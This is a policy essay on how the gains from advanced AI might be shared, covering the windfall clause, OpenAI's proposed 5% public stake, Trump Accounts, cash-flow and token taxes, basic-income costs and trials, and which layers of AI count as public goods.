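In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked when competing firms would want to sign such a clause. They found that it could make a race between AI developers safer, which had not been its inventors' aim.

They started from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the chance of avoiding disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 − *e* to a losing firm, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0.5, losing to a safe rival is half as bad as a disaster.

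Suppose there are two firms, and the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth *s* − 0.2 to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two amounts are equal at *s* = 0.2/*e*. If the leader chose a higher *s*, the follower would cut its safety and win, so the leader goes no higher. When *e* is 0.5, the leader stops at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

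Now suppose both firms promise 71% of the prize to good causes, and each values a donated prize at 60% of one it keeps. Winning is worth less than before, but losing is not much worse than winning, because most of the money goes to good causes whichever firm wins. The follower no longer gains by overtaking, even when the leader is completely safe. The promises raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71 and the follower's from 0.20 to 0.57.

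In the paper's main example, two firms sign the agreement before either knows who is ahead. They gain from pledging the whole prize if they value donated money at least roughly 60% as much as money they keep. They are more willing to sign when there are more competitors or more enmity between them, because the race they are escaping is more dangerous. Finding out who leads usually doesn't make them want to quit the agreement, although the leader would often prefer a weaker clause. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it could be perfectly safe without the agreement, and so gains nothing from signing.

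The model assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that there is one winner, that firms keep their promises and that nobody can reach a windfall without risking disaster. How much firms value donated money matters even more than these assumptions. If disaster means human extinction, executives might well think a world where charities get the profits is 60% as good as one where they get the profits themselves. Shareholders would see almost no value in a donated prize if disaster only means a ban on the product, and they wouldn't sign.

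The model also shows a large gain in safety only when pledges are far bigger than anyone has suggested. O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule would take about 10% of a firm's profits if those profits equalled 2% of world output. In the race above, a 10% pledge raises the leader's safety from 0.40 to only 0.43. The result therefore supports a much harsher clause and hardly supports the mild one. No leading developer has adopted even the mild one. Valenti, who has proposed a successor to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that it has "mostly sat on the shelf".

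### Waiting for a giant

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, made the main objection to the clause in 2024. Its paper *Predistribution over Redistribution* accepts that moving money afterwards may be essential, but argues for giving people the means to benefit from AI from the start, so that inequality grows less. The windfall clause has little effect until a company's income exceeds the total output of most countries. By then, people who lost their jobs along the way will have waited years for help, and the company will have had years to gain influence over whoever might enforce the contract.

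The illustrative schedule makes this worse because it applies to each company separately. Suppose AI profits reach 9% of world output. If a single firm earns them all, it owes about $1.9 trillion a year. If ten equal firms earn them, each stays under the 1% threshold and together they owe $96 billion, a twentieth as much, even though the same amount of income has shifted from wages to profits. The industry today is much closer to the ten-firm case.

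A lower threshold would fix some of this, but it would also make firms less willing to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues would reply that they designed the clause for one unlikely situation and want other policies alongside it. That is reasonable, but it means the clause is insurance against a monopoly and does little for a bookkeeper who loses their job next year.

### Caps, foundations and pledges

OpenAI once had a commitment stronger than a windfall clause. From 2019 it capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for those in the first round, and everything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares, which have no cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

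Whether the public lost out from this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and their returns were capped at 100 times that, or $1 trillion.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

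The foundation is better off if profits are modest, but it gave up most of its claim to extreme profits, which the windfall clause was meant to cover. Its right to extra shares restores some of that claim, but far from all of it.

The cap lasted only six years, although it was a binding contract. The parties to a contract can agree to change it, and the nonprofit that stood to receive the money also controlled the company that needed new investors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the change and allowed it with conditions. The recipient under a windfall clause should therefore be independent of the firm and preferably unable to waive its claim.

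The foundation's present stake is harder to undo than a promise, because the foundation already owns it. The attorneys general can act if the foundation misuses it. But no member of the public can demand a payment, and the foundation decides how fast to give. It has said it will commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's risks, hundreds of times what it granted in 2025.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have made a personal promise instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that they had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, their 12.6% of the company was worth about $163 billion, so the pledge would come to about $130 billion, three times the stake OpenAI has talked about giving. But press reports in November described the pledge as voluntary and revocable, and American courts don't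 enforce a general announcement that names no recipient or date. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a binding version, the Founders Pledge, under which entrepreneurs commit to give a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Anthropic's founders could also give the money away without losing any power, since they hold their majority of the votes separately from their wealth.

### OpenAI's 5%

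A donated stake avoids much of this uncertainty, because the public would own the shares from the first day. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposed a public wealth fund, which The Next Web (2026) describes as a plan for AI companies to pool donated equity for citizens' benefit. By June, Altman had been pressing the idea on the Trump administration for about a year. Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026) reported that month that industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind.

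The Financial Times made public on 2 July the 5% plan, under which OpenAI would donate its shares rather than sell them. OpenAI wanted other American AI companies to match the gift, but it was unclear whether they would, according to GMA News' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. Tom's Hardware noted that none of them, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, had shown any sign of joining. Anthropic had already stayed out of the discussion in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), and in July it denied having held any such talks. It had, however, published its own idea of capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

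OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time, so a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, it would have $2.13 billion to divide among 342 million Americans, or about $6 each. At OpenAI's reported November valuation of $1.25 trillion, each person would get about $9. OpenAI pays no dividend, so the fund would have to sell shares to make these payments.

Other shareholders would bear the cost, since OpenAI would issue new shares that dilute theirs. If the OpenAI Foundation still held 26%, about $11 billion of the $42.6 billion would come from a charity that already exists to benefit humanity. Moving that part to a fund for Americans would change which people benefit, but it wouldn't make private owners share more.

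OpenAI's wish for the other companies to join is understandable politically, but the economic reason for it is weak. Promising cash would leave a company with less to spend on chips than a rival that promised nothing, whereas giving away newly issued shares uses no cash, so OpenAI could go first and still compete.

The plan has not been quick either. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a deal would probably need an act of Congress, unlike the government's stake in Intel, which rested on an existing law to support chipmakers. By early December neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement.

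### Trump Accounts

One version of the plan would put the AI shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that the federal government launched on 4 July 2026. Voluntary giving to these accounts has moved fast. The government automatically opened about 70 million of them, one for each eligible child under 18 with a Social Security number, but parents must claim an account before the child can use the money in it (Cirrone, *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*, October 2026). The Treasury puts in $1,000 for children born from 2025 to 2028. By 1 December the accounts held more than $9 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That is an average of about $130 across all 70 million accounts.

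Much of the money promised to Trump Accounts comes from technology fortunes. The computer maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion. In July Gwynne Shotwell, the president of the rocket company SpaceX, promised one SpaceX share, then worth $165, to each of more than two million children (Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). At the end of November SpaceX and Elon Musk said they would give two shares to every active account (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). SpaceX took over Musk's AI company xAI in February, so this is already a gift of AI stock to the public, made without any new fund. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that one of Anthropic's co-founders planned a large donation, but did not give a name or an amount (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*).

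If OpenAI's $42.6 billion went into the 70 million accounts, each child would get a single payment of about $609. But the accounts may hold only funds that track the broad American stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Congress would have to change that rule, or somebody would have to sell the OpenAI shares and buy index funds with the proceeds. The SpaceX gifts face the same problem. Selling would give up the special claim on AI that was the point of the gift, though the loss may be smaller than it seems because technology companies with large AI businesses already make up much of the S&P 500.

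As a way of sharing gains widely, the accounts have two larger weaknesses. They leave out adults, including nearly everyone who might lose a job to AI in the next few years. They also allow richer families to build up far more, because families and others can add up to $5,000 a year for each child. At a 5% return, a child with only the government's $1,000 would have about $2,400 at 18, while a child whose parents pay in the maximum every year would have more than $140,000. Charities and governments can give on top of that limit and direct the money to poorer children, but then donors choose who benefits. Fortune (2026) reported that Shotwell's gift favours children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas, especially near the donor's home in central Texas.

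### Whether the companies are buying protection

Critics say companies make these offers to buy goodwill in Washington. OpenAI's talks became public just after the government delayed its GPT-5.6 model, while the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful systems. Investors told Axios the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". Zuckerman suspects the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post, calls the plan either hype or far too little to cover the damage.

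The critics are probably right about motive, and supporters of agreed transfers should admit it. O'Keefe and colleagues list a lower risk of expropriation among the reasons for a firm to sign a windfall clause. One precedent they cite is a Belgian company that made a fortune mining uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about calls to nationalise it, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

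But a self-interested gift can still be worth taking, depending on what the company gets in return. Half of OpenAI was worth $426 billion at its July valuation, so a 5% gift that removed the threat of Sanders's levy could have saved the owners far more than it cost them. If the gift came with no conditions, Congress could accept it and tax the company anyway. The terms to look for are shares that OpenAI cannot take back, a trustee who answers to neither the company nor the White House, and no link between the gift and the approval of any model. None of the reports from July describes terms like these, and the talks may never have got that far.

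Supporters can also reply that the $6 could grow with the stake, though it would grow slowly. If the shares gained 10% a year and the fund paid out nothing for 20 years, its $42.6 billion would become about $287 billion, and a 5% payout would then be $42 a person. The better reply is that other companies could join the fund that the first gift creates. Sanders's office valued all the companies its bill covers at $14 trillion. If each gave 5%, the yearly payment would start at about $100 a person and reach about $690 after the same 20 years of growth. That would be a substantial payment, but most of the money would have to come from chipmakers and cloud companies, none of which has offered anything so far.

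## The case for taxing the gains and paying people

People who favour taxing AI's gains argue that a government needs revenue, not shares. It can tax companies without being offered a stake in them. The United States already taxes the taxable profit of American corporations at 21%, and it owns shares in hardly any of them. A tax can also reach many companies that profit from AI but don't sell it. If an insurer's profits rise because AI lets it manage with half its staff, a profits tax collects part of the gain, while a fund of AI companies' shares collects nothing from the insurer.

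### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

In June 2026, Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework in which the government's response depends on the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). The rate was 4.3% at the time (Huamani, 2026).

| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults and could hold shares in AI companies | Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job; training grants; tax credits for firms that retrain staff instead of dismissing them; easier entry to licensed occupations |
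| About 10% | Unemployment insurance that lasts longer and extends automatically | Monthly payments to people whose insurance has run out; help for the hardest-hit industries; rules to slow job losses, applied to all firms alike |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, paid for by new taxes | Basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shares for workers; more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching |

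New taxes appear only in the last row. Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes, levies on AI use and taxes on the digital sector as candidates, but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. Its chief executive, Amodei, is slightly more definite in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he suggests paying for a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. In January he had already called progressive taxation the most obvious way for government to redistribute wealth, according to Fortune (2026).

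The framework leaves a large gap between 10% and the historical peaks. American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in the Depression. A rise from 10% to 15% would put over eight million more people out of work, and Anthropic proposes no new source of revenue for them. The unemployment rate also doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work or who kept their jobs at lower pay. Anthropic acknowledges this and wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of income too, but it sets no thresholds for them. The company also promised $350 million, about 2% of one quarter's revenue, for research and fellowships. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents this as part of the company's willingness to help fund the response.

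OpenAI's April policy paper recommends relying more on taxes on capital, such as higher taxes on corporate income and on "capital gains at the top" (Fortune, 2026). It also suggests exploring taxes on automated labour and on sustained AI-driven returns. CFO Dive reported that OpenAI would pair the higher taxes with incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers. OpenAI gives no rates, and a higher corporate tax would cost it little while it makes losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026).

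Both companies want new taxes because the present system depends on wages. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. For example, if wages make up 60% of national income and are taxed at 25%, and the other 40% goes to owners of capital and is taxed at 10%, the government collects 19% of national income. If the wage share dropped to 30%, the same rates would bring in only 14.5%. The economy would have to grow by 31% for the government to collect as much money as before. Advanced AI could produce that much growth, so revenue need not fall, but more people would also need support.

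### A tax that works like a share

The most thorough treatment by economists is Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which he discloses in a shorter version, *The future of tax policy* (2026). The full paper builds on the distinction between the normal return, which is the minimum people need before they will invest, and economic rent, which is any return above that. In theory, a cash-flow tax can fall only on the rent, so it need not discourage investment.

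Suppose a project costs $100 million and brings in $130 million in present value, which already allows for the return investors could get elsewhere. The $30 million gain is rent. Under a 40% cash-flow tax, the government refunds 40% of what the owners spend and takes 40% of what comes in.

| $ million | Whole project | State | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Receipts | 130 | 52 | 78 |
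| Gain | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The owners keep $18 million of the $30 million gain and still invest, because $78 million on $60 million is the same 30% return as $130 million on $100 million. The state is in the same position as an investor who bought 40% of the project at cost and never votes. A 40% cash-flow tax therefore gives the public the equivalent of a non-voting 40% share in every business it covers, including those not yet founded.

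The refund has to cover failures too. Suppose the same $100 million has an even chance of returning $260 million or nothing. The average receipts are still $130 million, and if the state refunds 40% of the cost in either case, the owners still gain $18 million on average. If the state refunds nothing when the project fails, the owners pay 40% of the $160 million profit, or $64 million, when it succeeds. The average tax is then $32 million, which is more than the $30 million average gain before tax, so nobody builds the project.

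American law is somewhere in between. A company can set its losses against later profits, but it gets no refund for them, so a start-up that fails never uses them. Korinek and Lockwood concede that treating gains and losses alike is difficult in practice. It would also be unpopular, because the Treasury would give up money years before it saw any return. On the $420 billion that big technology companies put into AI infrastructure in 2025, it would have given up $168 billion in refunds or lower tax bills.

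Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates for 2025 of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against the official 21%. Part of the gap arises because companies can deduct the full cost of much of their equipment at once. A cash-flow tax would also allow this, and the Treasury should recover the money when the servers earn income. But companies can also deduct much of the interest on loans used to buy the equipment, which a proper cash-flow tax would not allow. Together, the two deductions can subsidise a data centre built with borrowed money, and Congress could end that subsidy without creating a tax on AI.

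Sanders's levy resembles a 50% silent share, except that the state pays none of the costs. If a covered company sold new stock to fund the $100 million project, its private owners would pay the full cost and keep half of the $130 million, or $65 million, so they would turn down any $100 million project worth less than $200 million. A 50% cash-flow tax would take $15 million, half of the project's $30 million gain, and the owners would still build it.

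Owning shares has advantages over the silent stake that a profit tax gives the government. Shares can carry votes. They also have value before the company earns a profit. A public fund that held OpenAI shares could have sold some in 2026, when the company had no profit to tax. Shares also entitle their owner to part of the company's worldwide earnings, wherever the company records them. Korinek and Lockwood add that equity works as insurance, because it pays most if wages, and the taxes on them, fall furthest.

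The same features also create risks. A fund that buys shares at today's prices pays for growth that investors already expect, and loses money if the boom ends. If Congress takes the shares without paying for them, investors will expect it to do so again. A government that can vote its shares may use those votes to protect the companies it owns from competitors or from its own regulators.

### How the other taxes compare

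| Tax | Who bears it | What it discourages | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | Mostly shareholders, and workers to some extent through lower pay | Investment, where firms cannot deduct its full cost at once | Recording profits in low-tax countries |
| Tax on rent | Owners of whatever is scarce or protected from competition | Very little, if the state shares losses | Disguising profit as a cost, such as fees to a sister company |
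| Capital gains tax | People who sell assets at a profit | Selling, and saving to some extent | Never selling, or giving the assets away |
| Consumption tax | Everyone who spends, including from old wealth | Paid work, because wages buy less | Cash deals, buying abroad, doing things at home |
| Tax on robots or computing | Firms that automate, then their customers | Buying productive machines | Relabelling the machines or moving them abroad |
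| Token tax | AI companies and their customers | Using AI, including where it is plainly useful | Foreign suppliers, or open-weight models on one's own computers |

**Corporate income tax** is the easiest tax to raise, because governments already collect it and it reaches companies that use AI, such as insurers, as well as the labs that develop it. Its main weakness is that companies can report their software profits in almost any country. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax on corporate profits, with higher rates for the most profitable companies. That would address the problem, but countries that depend on low tax rates to attract companies would have to agree to it, as would the United States, where most of the companies are based.

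**Capital gains tax.** The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, estimates that people with incomes above $10 million pay 40% of all capital gains taxes, according to Fortune (2026). He would raise these taxes and exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. The tax falls on the rich, but only when they sell assets. If Anthropic's founders sold their $163 billion stake, and had paid almost nothing for it, a tax at the top federal rate of 23.8% would raise about $39 billion. If they gave 80% of the shares to charity, as they have pledged, and sold the rest, it would raise about $8 billion. If they kept the shares until they died, their heirs would owe no capital gains tax on the gains made before then, though the estate might be taxed. Pension funds, charities and most foreign investors don't pay the tax at all.

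**Consumption tax.** Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing consumption in a period when AI does most of the work but people still do the consuming. A constant tax on spending is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 25% tax on purchases, someone with $125 can buy $100 of goods, just as if the state had taken 20% of the money beforehand, whether it came from a pay cheque or a billionaire's fortune. The tax doesn't penalise saving, because people face the same rate whether they spend this year or in 20 years. The poor spend nearly everything they have, but the government can make the whole arrangement progressive by paying everyone the same amount. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, also supports a move towards taxing consumption, and considers it justified whatever happens with AI.

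A consumption tax misses most of the wealth of people whose fortunes grow much faster than they could spend them. An owner with $20 billion who lives on $20 million a year spends only 0.1 per cent of the fortune. The owner can still use the rest to buy companies and political influence, so the tax does little for anyone worried mainly about the power that wealth brings.

**Taxes on robots, computing and tokens.** Tokens are the small units of text or other data that AI models process, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Korinek and Lockwood accept a token tax when a household buys an AI service for itself, because it is then a consumption tax. When a business buys the service, the tax makes production more expensive, as does a tax on robots or chips. A farm that gives up a useful machine because of such a tax produces less, which leaves less to share.

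Some economists still see a role for such taxes. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy with manual workers, cognitive workers and AI, and find that a government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider moving into manual jobs. This may happen once AI can replace people across enough cognitive tasks. A tax can also encourage inventors to build tools that help workers instead of replacing them, although Korinek and Lockwood expect this to stop working once labour has lost most of its value.

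A cheaper first step would be to remove the tax bias against training workers. Firms can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but face limits when they deduct worker training, a disparity that Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center criticises in a set of policy proposals that Anthropic published. Removing it would help workers without making any machine more expensive than its true cost.

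In August 2026 Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a token tax bill that Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* contrasts with Sanders's broader bill. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the money would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure and care. The rates would rise automatically once unemployment passed 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that taxing the larger amount stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

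*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, from Bloomberg Government, reports that the former congressional budget chief Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts anyone can say what one token is. Taxing a percentage of the price is a sensible answer to him. It also avoids a problem with a fixed charge per token. The AI Daily Brief points out that a fixed charge becomes confiscatory as token prices collapse, since $1 per million tokens is a 10% tax when they sell for $10 and a 1,000% tax when they sell for 10 cents.

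But a tax on revenue applies whether or not the company makes money. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have taken $510 million and nearly doubled the company's operating loss. Supporters of the tax see this as an advantage, because a profits tax would have collected nothing. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers began debating which tax to use before settling its purpose. If a tax meant to prevent automation succeeds, firms stop automating and pay nothing, which leaves no revenue from it to fund a basic income.

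Korinek and Lockwood also consider a much stranger future, in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, so that taxes on wages and on human spending both run dry. People would then live on a tax on the AI's capital, and the question would be how much to harvest each year and how much to leave to grow. If the state takes a fraction *τ* every year, what people consume in year *t* is proportional to *τ*(1 − *τ*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Suppose people value consumption next year at *β* times consumption now, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare. The best rate is then

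*τ* = 1 − *β*,

or 4% a year if *β* is 0.96. The growth rate of the AI economy drops out, which is surprising, but it depends on the assumption about doublings. With another standard assumption and fast growth, the best rate is about 11%. The model also assumes that the AI systems pay what they owe, and in a world where they own everything that would be the hardest part.

### What a basic income would cost

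The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, about a tenth of national output and more than 60% of what the federal government collected in 2025. The corporate income tax raised only about $450 billion that year. AI companies are far too small to fund this alone. All of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would pay each adult about $250 a year.

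The gross figure exaggerates the burden, because most people would pay part of the money back in tax. American households consume about $21 trillion a year, so a tax of about 15.4% on all consumption would cover the cost. Someone who spends $30,000 would pay about $4,600 and come out $7,400 ahead, someone who spends $78,000 would break even, and someone who spends $300,000 would lose about $34,000. Real consumption taxes leave out a lot, including much of health care and the value of living in one's own house. If the tax covered only half of consumption, the rate would need to be about 31%. Scrapping existing benefits could lower the rate, but the average retired worker already gets about twice the proposed payment from Social Security, so many pensioners would be worse off.

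These numbers make a full basic income very hard to introduce today, but it would be much easier to afford in the future it is meant for. In September Anthropic modelled three economic scenarios. In the most extreme, AI takes over nearly all knowledge work and the economy grows 15% a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). At that pace the economy doubles in about five years, and the same $12,000 would take a twentieth of output.

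### What happens when people get the money

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, ran the largest American trial of recent years. It recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Starting in late 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, got $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000 served as a control group and got $50 a month.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced employment by two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's. A later version of the paper reports a 3.9-point fall in employment and a $2,000 gap in income. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure, and they did not end up in better jobs. *Does Income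 Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress fell and people could afford food more easily, but these improvements had faded by the second year. Recipients spent more on medical care, but neither blood tests nor questionnaires showed any gain in physical health.

A German trial that ended in 2024 had better results. Just over 100 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They went on working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group, but were more satisfied with their lives. The sample was small, and Germans already had public health insurance and a stronger safety net than Americans. In another American trial, Baby's First Years, mothers with low incomes received $333 a month from the birth of a child. In 2025, researchers reported no measurable benefit to the children's development at age four.

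The trials don't suggest that people stop working when they get a modest sum, and economists who studied Alaska's smaller yearly dividend found no fall in total employment. The trials also give little evidence that cash improves health or children's lives. Both findings matter less for AI policy than they seem to, because the recipients could still find jobs and the payments came on top of their wages. If AI has removed the jobs, it hardly matters that people want to work an hour or two less, and the payment only has to replace income. No trial has tested payments under those conditions, and none has included the taxes that a national programme would need.

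### Too late, or too easy to repeal

Supporters of public stakes object that Congress will tax AI only after the damage is done, and that a later Congress can repeal the tax. History supports both worries. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, describes the great tax innovations of the past as sometimes late responses to economic upheaval. Amodei himself complains in his essay that Congress can take years to act while AI changes in months, which is hard to reconcile with a framework that delays new taxes until unemployment has broken records.

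But governments can move fast once tax and payment systems exist. The top rate of US income tax was 7% in 1913, when the modern tax began, and 77% in 1918. In 2020 the first pandemic payments reached bank accounts less than three weeks after Congress approved them. Supporters of taxation therefore recommend passing the law early, at low rates, with increases built in. Casar's bill does this, although its trigger, unemployment, is a poor one by itself. A trigger based on labour's share of income would also respond to falling wages. Casar's and Sanders's bills will both lapse when the current Congress ends.

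A stronger objection is that a later government could cut or repeal the tax. The top income tax rate had fallen back to 25% by 1925, and in 2017 Congress cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%. A government can also sell shares it owns, but it at least gets paid for them, while it gets nothing for giving up a tax. Supporters reply that people would defend a cheque that goes to every adult, as they have defended Social Security since the 1930s. That would protect the payment better than the tax that funds it, because Congress could borrow to keep sending cheques for years.

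## The case for providing AI itself as a public good

A citizen who gets a yearly cheque, whether from a public fund or from a tax, still has to buy AI from the companies that sell it, on their terms. Supporters of public AI want everyone to be able to use capable AI at or near cost, and want publicly accountable bodies to decide how at least some of it works. In the bookkeeping example, the shop would pay about $30 a month instead of the monopolist's $99, and there would be no rent to tax. Part of this benefit would also be hard to repeal, because a later Congress could close a public AI service but could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

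Only some parts of AI are public goods in the economist's sense, and the answers people ask it for are not among them.

### Which parts of AI pass the test

The test goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who set out his theory of public goods in 1954 (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) combines it with a grid by Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, which sorts goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether people can be kept from using them. Food is a private good, because one person's meal leaves less for others and a shop can refuse to sell it. Fish stocks also run down with use, but it is hard to keep anyone from fishing. Any number of people can share a "club good" such as a streaming service, but only if they pay. Any number of people can also share a public good,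 but it is hard to exclude anyone from it. The Ostroms stressed that both properties come in degrees, and for AI they vary a great deal from one layer to the next.

| Layer | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep people out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No | No | Public |
| Open weights | No | Hardly, once copies are in circulation | Very nearly public |
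| Training data | No | Yes, unless the owner publishes it | Public if open, club if closed |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Answers served to users | Yes, when the chips are busy | Yes, with a password or a price | Private, or club when there is spare capacity |
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |

Open weights pass the test, but a large model needs expensive chips to run, so people without them cannot use it. For this reason, *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open-source AI will not give everyone access by itself. It calls for public funding for data, for the further training that makes a model useful, and for inference (running the finished model). *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) similarly distinguishes AI's informational benefits, which do not run out, from the chips and energy that people compete for.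 It proposes public utilities that would manage demand partly through prices, as modern electricity grids do.

The same data can move from one category to another when fewer people can use it. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for publicly controlled AI, warns in *Infrastructure for the Common Good* that large AI firms are buying exclusive rights to publishers' collections, while writers and artists are restricting access to work they used to share freely.

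Safety research has the strongest case for public funding. If a researcher publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every developer can adopt it, and people who paid nothing for the research are safer too. Companies have good reason to fund safety research that makes their products easier to sell, but much less reason to fund work that mainly protects people who aren't their customers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) discusses AI safety as a public good at the global level.

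Schools and libraries fail both parts of the test, since they can turn people away, and a place in a full classroom or the only copy of a book can't go to two people at once. Governments provide both free anyway, because voters think everyone should have them and because people gain from having educated neighbours. The economist James Buchanan called the strict definition "highly restrictive" in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, and in *Which Goods Should Be Public* he asked instead when people would choose to organise the supply of something together. Free AI answers for everyone would be public goods in this looser sense. Samuelson's theory doesn't justify providing them, so supporters have to argue for them as people argue for schools.

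### Three users and a model that nobody builds

Suppose an open bookkeeping model would cost $100,000 to train. A shopkeepers' association would pay up to $60,000 to have it, an accounting college up to $40,000 and a software start-up up to $20,000. None of them would pay for it alone. But all three could use the same model, so it would be worth $120,000 to them together, $20,000 more than it would cost.

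Samuelson's rule says to add up the valuations of everyone who shares a public good and compare the sum with the cost. In its full form, it also says how much of the good to provide. The community should keep improving the model until

*MB*<sub>1</sub> + *MB*<sub>2</sub> + *MB*<sub>3</sub> = *MC*,

where each *MB* (marginal benefit) is what one user would pay for a little more of the good, and *MC* (marginal cost) is what that little more costs. If a second language would add $50,000 to the bill and the three users value it at $20,000, $15,000 and $5,000, they should do without it.

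The three could club together, but each would rather let the other two pay, and each has a reason to understate what the model is worth to it. A company could try to solve this by putting the model behind a password and selling access:

| Price of access | Buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 1 | $60,000 |
| $40,000 | 2 | $80,000 |
| $20,000 | 3 | $60,000 |

No single price brings in $100,000, so the company doesn't build the model. It could cover its costs by charging each customer a different price, but only if it knew what each would pay. If the company had built the model anyway and charged $40,000, the start-up would go without, although giving it a copy would cost almost nothing.

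A government could pay for the model out of taxes and publish the weights. But it wouldn't know the valuations either, so it could easily fund a model worth less than it cost. Splitting the cost equally would also charge the start-up $33,333 for something it values at $20,000. The rule shows that worthwhile projects can go unbuilt, but it does little to help an official find them.

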